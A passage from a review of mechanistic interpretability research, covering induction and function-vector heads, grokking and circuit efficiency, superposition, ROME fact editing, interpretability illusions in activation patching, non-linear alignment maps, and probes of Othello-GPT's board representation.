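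Accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, and long before function-vector heads did. Anyone with only this timeline would have credited induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues did. Ablations of the finished models point to function-vector heads instead. Both conclusions could be right if the models changed mechanism during training.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for the heads that changed. Models might have to learn induction before they can learn function vectors, or these heads might do both jobs, with induction becoming less visible as their attention spreads. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of harm, but it does not account for heads that carry function vectors without ever having scored highly on induction. The change may happen only in models above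 a certain size. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a model with 14 million parameters kept copying throughout training.

Checkpoints cannot show whether the induction stage was necessary, because every model in the sample went through it. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the usual text but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted correctly. They call this method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

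The method greatly reduced copying. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model, which developed gradually. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this control continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%. The Hapax model scored 13.3%, so copying fell because of which tokens it ignored, not how many.

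They then tested the models on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, where copying from the prompt is not supposed to help. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, though, so the right one may appear among the examples and could be copied. They therefore ran a second test in which the right answer never appeared among the examples. They also trained a stricter model, ignoring its errors on near-repetitions too.

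| | Ordinary | Hapax | Stricter Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens ignored in training | 0% | 31.7% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy when examples may contain the answer | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when they never do | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The Hapax model did better than the ordinary one on the second test, and both models began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered for the tasks. This is good evidence that models do not need the sudden appearance of induction heads to learn tasks from examples.

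It is weaker evidence that they need no induction at all, because some induction remained. The stricter model had less induction and lower average accuracy than the ordinary model on both tests, but it may simply have learned less because it ignored more than half of its training text. The main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy on some tasks was very low for every model.

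Şahin and colleagues also explain the jump that started the dispute. The token-loss difference got worse as the Hapax model trained, even while it learned the tasks. When they recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The change that Olsson and colleagues found in training was real, but it was mostly in the ability to copy.

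Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random sequences, each followed by a repeat of itself, into the early training of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than without the extra sequences. The extra sequences made little difference on standard tests, and the largest model did better on simple tasks such as capitalising words when trained only on natural text.

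Removing the top induction heads from that natural-text model lowered its score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Removing the top induction heads from the model trained with added repetition lowered its score by 14.5%. The added repetition had made induction easier to see in some models without making it more important. However, Sabry and Belz compared induction heads only with random heads, so some of the damage may have come from heads that also carried function vectors. The repeated sequences also replaced natural text, which could have lowered performance for reasons unrelated to induction.

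Which heads matter more depends on the task. Induction heads account for most of the copying that the older measure detected, while function-vector heads contribute more than induction heads when larger models learn a task from examples. Researchers don't yet know whether function-vector heads need some induction to develop.

### Sudden discovery or gradual growth

A network trained on modular addition often gets every sum in its training data right while its accuracy on new sums stays low for thousands of steps. That accuracy then rises quickly to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Judging by accuracy alone, it looks as though the network memorised the answers and then suddenly learned the rule.

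Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the rule had been forming all along. They first worked out how a finished network adds numbers by treating them as angles. From this they derived progress measures, which track how much of the finished mechanism is present at earlier checkpoints. For example, a researcher could keep only the waves that the final algorithm uses and test how well an earlier checkpoint adds with them.

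The measures showed that the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the general circuit while its accuracy on new sums was still poor, and finally removed the memorising components. Accuracy on new sums jumped in this last phase because the general circuit was already in place. This refutes the idea of a sudden discovery, at least for these networks.

This method requires researchers to understand the finished mechanism first. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, they usually define progress measures from that mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can miss a different mechanism that the network used temporarily. It may also fail to distinguish similar mechanisms. The clock and pizza mechanisms use the same kind of waves, so a measure that tracks those waves would probably rise whichever of the two a network was learning.

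### Why a network would replace what it has memorised

The phases do not explain why training continues to change a network that already gets its training data right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is more efficient, in the sense that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training with weight decay minimises

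prediction loss + (α/2) · (size of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Higher scores for the right answers reduce the first term, but they normally require larger weights, which increase the second. If two circuits both give the right answers, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

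Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that worked only on the training data and one that worked everywhere. Training adjusted how strongly each table influenced the answer, and the simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, performance on new data never improved. When both tables could be learned equally quickly, it improved without a delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but a real network might grok for other reasons.

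The account also implies that the size of the dataset affects which circuit training favours. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit can stay the same as the dataset grows. Suppose the general circuit always needs weights of size 30, and the memorising circuit needs one unit for every 20 examples. The two are equally efficient at 600 examples. At 2,000 examples, the memorising circuit needs weights of size 100, so training should favour the general circuit. At 200 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 10, so training should favour it.

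Varma and colleagues used this to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In "ungrokking", a network that has already learned the general rule should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the data. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and only partly generalise. They report that experiments confirmed both predictions. Networks fell from perfect to low accuracy on new data after the dataset shrank, and in one example near the critical size, accuracy rose late in training but stopped at 83%.

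These results are stronger evidence for the account than its fit to ordinary grokking. Varma and colleagues list several rival explanations, including spikes in the loss, the size of the initial weights and random drift between equally good solutions. Each fits the delayed jump because its proponents designed it to, so the jump barely helps to choose between them. Nobody could have designed an explanation to fit ungrokking before anyone had seen it. The date of a prediction does not itself change the likelihood ratio, but researchers who already know a result can adjust an account until the result looks probable, and it is then hard to tell how probable the account really made it.

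Ungrokking was a riskier prediction than semi-grokking. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, since training near the critical size might also have produced one circuit or the other, so its absence would not have refuted the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, however, and that could look similar to ungrokking. Varma and colleagues therefore made the prediction more specific. Ungrokking should happen even if the researchers only remove examples and add none, it should set in sharply around one dataset size, and the final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting gives no obvious reason to expect any of these.

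Other findings limit the efficiency account more than they contradict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Liu and colleagues could produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and that they also found it outside arithmetic. The efficiency account assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn, and the initial weights may help explain why. The account also relies on a pressure towards small weights, so it does not cover networks that generalise late without one. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers attributed grokking to the transformer architecture, an explanation that failed when others found grokking in other kinds of network.

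### Can 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

Interpretability researchers widely believe that networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. They call this superposition, and it works if only a few concepts are active at once. Whether a network can also compute more functions than it has neurons is a harder question, because each neuron applies its non-linear rule only once per input.

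In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that seemed to perform computation in superposition. It received 100 numbers, most of them zero, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each, with only 50 neurons to apply ReLU. A simple solution, computing ReLU exactly for 50 of the numbers and ignoring the rest, gives an average loss of 0.0833. The trained network did better, so it appeared to be sharing neurons among all 100. But Braun and colleagues suspected that this might be subtly different from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less than expected on most of the inputs being zero.

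Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to a side effect of the architecture. The network stored the 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a shortcut carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions are never exactly perpendicular, so each input leaked slightly into the others' outputs. If two directions overlap by 0.03 and the second input is 1, the shortcut adds 0.03 to the first output even when the first input is 0. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling this leak. Their task was therefore to produce

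ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for all the leaks. The second part is linear mixing, and reducing that error does not require any extra ReLU functions.

Writing the task this way let Bhagat and colleagues change M directly and retrain. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on inputs that were mostly zero. A random M restored the advantage, which grew with the size of M's entries until they reached about 0.03. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by roughly this much, so the original design happened to have about the most helpful amount of leakage.

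The leaks might still have helped only by letting training find a good way of sharing neurons, which the network could then use without the leaks. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network that had been trained with leaks, but with M set to zero. Its loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. If the network had learned to compute all 100 functions, it should have kept at least some of its advantage.

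This shows that the original network is not an example of computation in superposition, but does not fully explain what the network does. Its neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M had the strongest effect. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone also beat the simple solution, but did not match the trained network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the case as a reason to check the mechanism behind a loss that falls below some baseline.

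With a further change to training, 50 neurons could do the task after all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leaks and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Suppose a network can make either one error of 1 and one of 0, or two errors of 0.75. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so the ordinary loss is lower when the network gets one answer exactly right. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so spreading the error gives a lower loss under the new measure.

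With the ordinary loss, the network learned only half of the 100 functions. With the new loss, it learned all of them about equally well, and the simple solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output weights detect that combination. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. Heimersheim had worked on all three studies, so one of the researchers who corrected the claim had also helped make it.

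### What a mechanism's history leaves out

Training can show what caused a mechanism to form without showing what it does in the finished network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, which learned to solve a task using induction heads in the second layer. Early in training, heads in the first layer also contributed directly to the answers. By the end, cutting those heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier checkpoints correctly showed how the first-layer heads had once helped, but only an ablation of the finished network could show that their direct contribution no longer mattered.

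Retraining has a related limit, because a network that cannot learn one mechanism may use the same parts differently. Şahin and colleagues looked at the ten heads in the Hapax model that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy. Six of them lowered that token's score, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1% when the answer could not appear among the examples, so it had been copying some of its answers. The Hapax model's success on the 34 tasks therefore does not mean that the ordinary model solves them without copying.

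## What have new kinds of intervention settled, and where did they mislead?

An intervention acts on the network that researchers disagree about, whereas retraining produces a new one. The earliest interventions removed or copied whole components, such as attention heads. Researchers have since learned to rewrite a single fact in a model's weights, copy activations along one direction, and swap what they take to be the intermediate steps of an algorithm. These methods often change a model's behaviour exactly as intended, but it has been harder to say what this reveals about how the model worked beforehand.

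### Where a language model keeps a fact

GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the model stores such facts. They mainly suspected the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. An MLP uses one matrix to turn a token's activations into a longer list of neuron activations, and a second matrix to turn that list into the MLP's output.

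They first used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs. In the first, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes more likely than it was in the second run, the restored activation carried information about the fact.

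Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("Needle", for example) recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs in their noisy state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the restored information had to act through the MLPs above.

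Their second method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the weights. It treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the list of neuron activations for the subject, averaged over several contexts. The new value v is an output that makes the model give the desired answer, such as "Paris". ROME replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

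and C summarises how the neuron activations usually vary. Since uᵀk = 1, the new matrix returns exactly v for the key k. If k is (1, 0) and C is the identity matrix, then u is also (1, 0), and the edit leaves the value for the key (0, 1) unchanged.

In 7,500 tests of ROME on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer almost every time, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. It still preferred the true answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 78.1% before editing. When Meng and colleagues tried editing at other tokens and layers, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This was close to where they had measured the strongest effects with causal tracing, and they took the agreement as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

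### Editing does not reveal the location

That agreement was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts. If edits work by overwriting a fact where it is stored, a fact that causal tracing places in layer 6 should be easier to edit in layer 6 than one it places in layer 18.

Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Causal tracing placed many of these facts well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. The researchers edited each fact at nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, gives a score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

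At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages slightly overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the other layers varied too little to leave much for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar with other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

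These results show that a successful edit to a layer does not establish that the model originally stored the fact there. An edit at layer 6 works about equally well whether tracing places the fact there or elsewhere, so its success is hardly evidence for either location. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If that is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer *can* hold the fact.

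The tracing results still hold, because they concern a different question from which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about which activations carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, and they credit it with showing the importance of MLPs at the last token of the subject. Editing at that token works better on average than editing at others. The researchers suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

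Asking which layer stores a fact may also be a mistake, because a fact spread over several layers has no single location for an edit to confirm. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that some representations span several layers. They also interpret experiments that edit or intervene on single layers, including work by Meng's team, as a sign that a layer is too coarse a unit.

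### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Activation patching can also mislead, for a reason that helps to explain why edits succeed in so many places. To patch along a direction, a researcher takes a unit vector v, measures how far the activations from two runs extend along it, and changes only that amount:

patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

where a comes from the run she is changing and a′ from the run she is copying. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that this can change a model's answer by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use.

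An example with two neurons shows how. The first neuron's activation always equals the input x, but its output weight is 0, so it can't affect anything later in the network. The second has an output weight of 2, but its activation is 0 for every input. The pair therefore always contributes 0 to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 in the run the researcher is changing and 5 in the run she is copying from, which gives activations of (1, 0) and (5, 0). Copying either neuron alone has no effect, because nothing later in the network uses the first neuron's value, and the second neuron is 0 in both runs. But she can patch along the diagonal between them, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The two activations have components 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2). Adding this to (1, 0) gives a patched activation of (3, 2), and the pair now adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output.

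In the full example, a third neuron also copies the input and has an output weight of 1, so the network normally outputs whatever it receives. After the patch it outputs 1 + 4 = 5, as if its input had been 5. The difference between the inputs came from the first neuron and the effect on the output came from the second, although neither normally affects the output. Someone who saw only the result would conclude that the diagonal represents the input.

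Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The output of heads in layers 7 and 8 determines whether later heads avoid the first or the second name. The researchers patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. If a patch replaces the information about order, the model should attend to the wrong name and output "John". They searched for directions to patch with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by repeatedly patching it and adjusting it according to the effect.

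They searched in the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary". A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means the model now prefers "John" on average.

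| What the patch copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, and copying all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. The effect of the direction in the residual stream did not depend on such a component, although the split there is approximate because it counts only what the three main name-copying heads read. That direction also closely resembled the one to which those heads were most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

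Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, since the test prompts used new names and sentence templates. The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The researchers could still find a direction among its neurons that changed the answer, and the effect was even stronger than with the trained weights. The patch therefore works about as well on an MLP that has learned nothing as on the trained one, so its success is no reason to think the trained MLP helps with the task.

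### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). (This is not the Wu who led the work on permutations.) They argue that good explanations would also fail Makelov and colleagues' test.

Their example is the same three-neuron network. Everybody agrees that the third neuron carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5. This is 20% of the full effect, so the test classifies the true direction as illusory.

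This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula needs a unit vector. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but here it makes the result better. Even so, the test fails to separate the true direction from the misleading diagonal in this network, with or without rescaling. The diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, and without it the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the true direction.

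The toy network may be a poor guide to GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the toy network's labels are arbitrary, because rotating its three hidden dimensions gives the diagonal the role of the true direction. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They argue that this would produce a less natural explanation, because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

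Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a network's representations can extend into dimensions that later layers don't use. A genuine representation will normally have some component in those dimensions, so finding one is not a sign of error. This is surely right, but it does not explain why the MLP direction loses most of its effect without that component, while the residual-stream direction loses little.

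They also question whether the MLP result was large enough to need explaining. The patch made GPT-2 switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The percentages in the table can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a reduction of about 50% with no change in the answer. But GPT-2's average odds started at about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a 46.7% reduction in the measure lowers them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components usually share a signal and three with this effect could change the answer.

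Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a model's recall of facts. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only transfer one particular answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work on any other pair.

The two teams hardly disagree about what GPT-2 does with the names. In Wu and colleagues' own search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the answer in about 70% of cases, while the best direction in the MLP switched it in 4%. Information about order entered mainly through the attention heads of layer 8. No single head was enough, and the two most important heads together switched the answer in less than 20% of cases.

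They still dispute how to describe the MLP. One description is that it plays no part in the task, and the other is that it contains two signals about the order of the names, which normally cancel each other. Both fit the results of patching the whole MLP and of patching the single direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Their argument implies that, if the second description were right, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair of signals. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this kind as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. The result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues on the practical question, because we learn little about an MLP from a structure that appears whatever the MLP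 has learned.

### Edits can open the same pathway

A rank-one edit resembles a patch along one direction. Both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, depending on the neuron activations along some direction. Makelov and colleagues used this resemblance to construct, for each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, an intervention on activations that closely imitated the edit. From layer 20 to layer 35, the edits and their imitations were very similar by every measure they used. When they removed the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the imitations' rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

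This gives a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues had observed. An edit needs something in the neurons that identifies the subject and some output that leads to the new answer. Many MLPs have both, whether or not they helped to recall the old answer, so ROME can build a new route from one to the other. That is fine for an editing method, which is supposed to change the model, but it means that a successful edit doesn't prove the method found the old fact.

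### Fitting an algorithm to a network

DAS belongs to a wider family of tests called interchange interventions, which Méloux and colleagues also used to compare a small network with proposed algorithms. One of the standard tasks presents four items and asks whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

An algorithm might check whether the items in each pair match, then answer "yes" if the two results are the same. For the base input (A, A, B, C), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In a second input, (D, E, F, F), the first pair does not match. If the researcher copies that intermediate result into the algorithm's run on the base input, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "yes". She then copies the activations that supposedly hold the same result from the network's run on the second input into its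 run on the base input. If the network's answer also becomes "yes", it passes the trial. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials on which the network and the altered algorithm give the same answer.

She first has to decide which activations hold the result. An alignment map translates the network's activations into new coordinates, and she assigns some of these to each step of the algorithm. She swaps those coordinates and then translates back to activations. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map, which DAS normally uses, can rotate the activation space so that a step can occupy any direction. A non-linear map can also bend the space.

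Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it if there is no limit on the map between the two. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, such a map can work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the original input from the activations and, after a swap, choose an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

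Training may not find a map even when one is proven to exist, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on new examples. On the four-item task, linear maps aligned two of the algorithms well with the early layers of a small network but much less well with the third layer. This difference seemed to show where the network did the computation. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and the difference disappeared.

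Sutter and colleagues then tried the most flexible maps on untrained networks with random weights, and accuracy was still over 80%. A third algorithm, which copies the first item and then does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% under every map. They think their maps were too small for it, since the activations did seem to identify the first item. The experiments therefore support the claim about "almost any algorithm" less fully than the theorem does, but the high accuracy on random networks is still a problem for the method.

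The results were more extreme with language models. The task was again to work out who receives something, and the algorithm first determines whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the alignment was 100% accurate for randomly initialised models of every size. The method also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

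An untrained model cannot be using an algorithm that it learned for this task. The map must be supplying most of the computation itself.

### What a restriction to linear maps buys

Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Their most flexible map, with eight layers, was nearly perfectly accurate from the start, so its accuracy could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

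The test becomes informative again if we assume that networks encode the relevant information linearly. A linear map can do little of the computation itself, so the test can fail, and it did fail on the untrained model. But that assumption needs its own evidence. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss a real algorithm that relies on those concepts. More flexible maps would find it, but they might also find algorithms in networks that don't implement them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be, and point out that researchers who train probes argued over the same trade-off without resolving it.

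Linearity is not always enough either. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear, and a random MLP also contained such a direction. In both cases, a control that repeated the intervention where the supposed mechanism could not exist exposed the problem. A test that an untrained network also passes has the same flaw as the sign reversals that seemed to support the coset account, because the rival explanation predicts the same result.

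### States that the network could reach

An intervention can also fail to distinguish between explanations because it puts the network in a state that no input would produce. In the three-neuron example, inputs of 1 and 5 produce activations of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), while patching along the diagonal produces (3, 2, 1). No input makes the second neuron equal 2, so the output of 5 shows how the network responds to an artificial state, not how it normally copies its input.

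This requirement needs qualifying, because patching the true direction also gives a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). That state differs from (5, 0, 5) only in the first neuron, which the rest of the network doesn't read, so it has the same effect as an ordinary state. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay among the states that inputs can produce, but that is guaranteed only when the researcher copies all the activations at a location rather than one direction.

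The patch in GPT-2's MLP does badly by this standard. The MLP's output normally gives the heads that copy names little information about the names' order, but after the patch it gave them a strong signal. The residual stream is a safer place to intervene, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it. Copying the learned direction there had a similar effect to copying the whole stream, as we would expect if the direction really carries the information.

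Causal tracing has a milder version of the same problem, since no text produces the noisy vectors it uses for "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues found that the results held up under different kinds of noise. But when Hase and colleagues designed editing tasks that increasingly resembled tracing, the clearest positive relationship between tracing results and editing success appeared in the task that added the same noise to the subject. Tracing may therefore partly measure how a model recovers a fact from a damaged input, which may differ from how it recalls the fact from an intact one.

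## Which disputes are half settled or still open?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers disagree about whether it contains a model of the board, partly because that phrase covers several claims: that the network encodes the board in its activations, that it works the board out with something like the rules of the game, and that it relies on the board when it learns new tasks. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but that claim could be true even if the other two are false. Researchers disagree in a similar way about how language models add whole numbers.

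Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing discs. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times but never leaves the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, with no information that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opens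 with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. But it could have learned a long list of correlations between moves without representing a board.

### How the network encodes the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, only a little lower than the 27 to 29% they had on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of neurons got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, though on the random network they did hardly better than linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

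Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but tested whether each disc was "mine" or "yours" to the player whose turn it was, rather than black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

A little algebra shows why this made such a difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is "mine" when m = c·t equals 1. Suppose the network stores m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes a score

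αm + βt + γ

which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A black disc gives (m, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the scores for these two cases add up to 2γ. A white disc gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those scores also add up to 2γ. One sum would have to be positive and the other negative, so no linear probe can succeed. A probe with a hidden layer can, because c = m·t and a few neurons are enough to compute this. It is the exclusive-or function again.

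Both teams had therefore measured correctly. The nonlinear probes presumably did the final multiplication themselves. Labeling discs this way also makes sense for the network, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that fit this explanation, some attending only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

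Editing the activations confirmed that the network uses the encoding, but did little to show which description was better. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations step by step until the board decoded by their nonlinear probe changed. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The average was 2.723 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the older method and 0.10 with the new one. The linear probe was better evidence on that question because it can do so little computation of its own.

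The resolution combined parts of both positions. Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board and encodes black and white nonlinearly, but wrong to infer that the board representation had no simple linear form.

There might still have been a second copy of the board elsewhere in the activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this by removing the directions their probes used after layer 5 and training new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they treat as chance for three possible states. That is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would be right for nearly half of all squares. The test found no sign of a second linear copy, but it could have missed a nonlinear one.

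### How much of a probe's score comes from the input

A probe can also score well because its target is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked several published probes by comparing each with a "floor", the accuracy of a predictor that sees simple features of the input but never the network's activations. The gap between the floor and the best possible score shows how much room the probe has to reveal anything more. Garg calculates the share of this room that a probe fills as

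(probe's score − floor) / (best possible score − floor)

For Othello the best possible score is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The strongest baseline uses information about who placed each disc and how long ago, but it ignores flips, so each disc keeps its original colour. It classified about 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state.

| What the probe reads | Nanda and colleagues' best accuracy | Garg's accuracy | Floor without flips |
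|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (linear) | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% |
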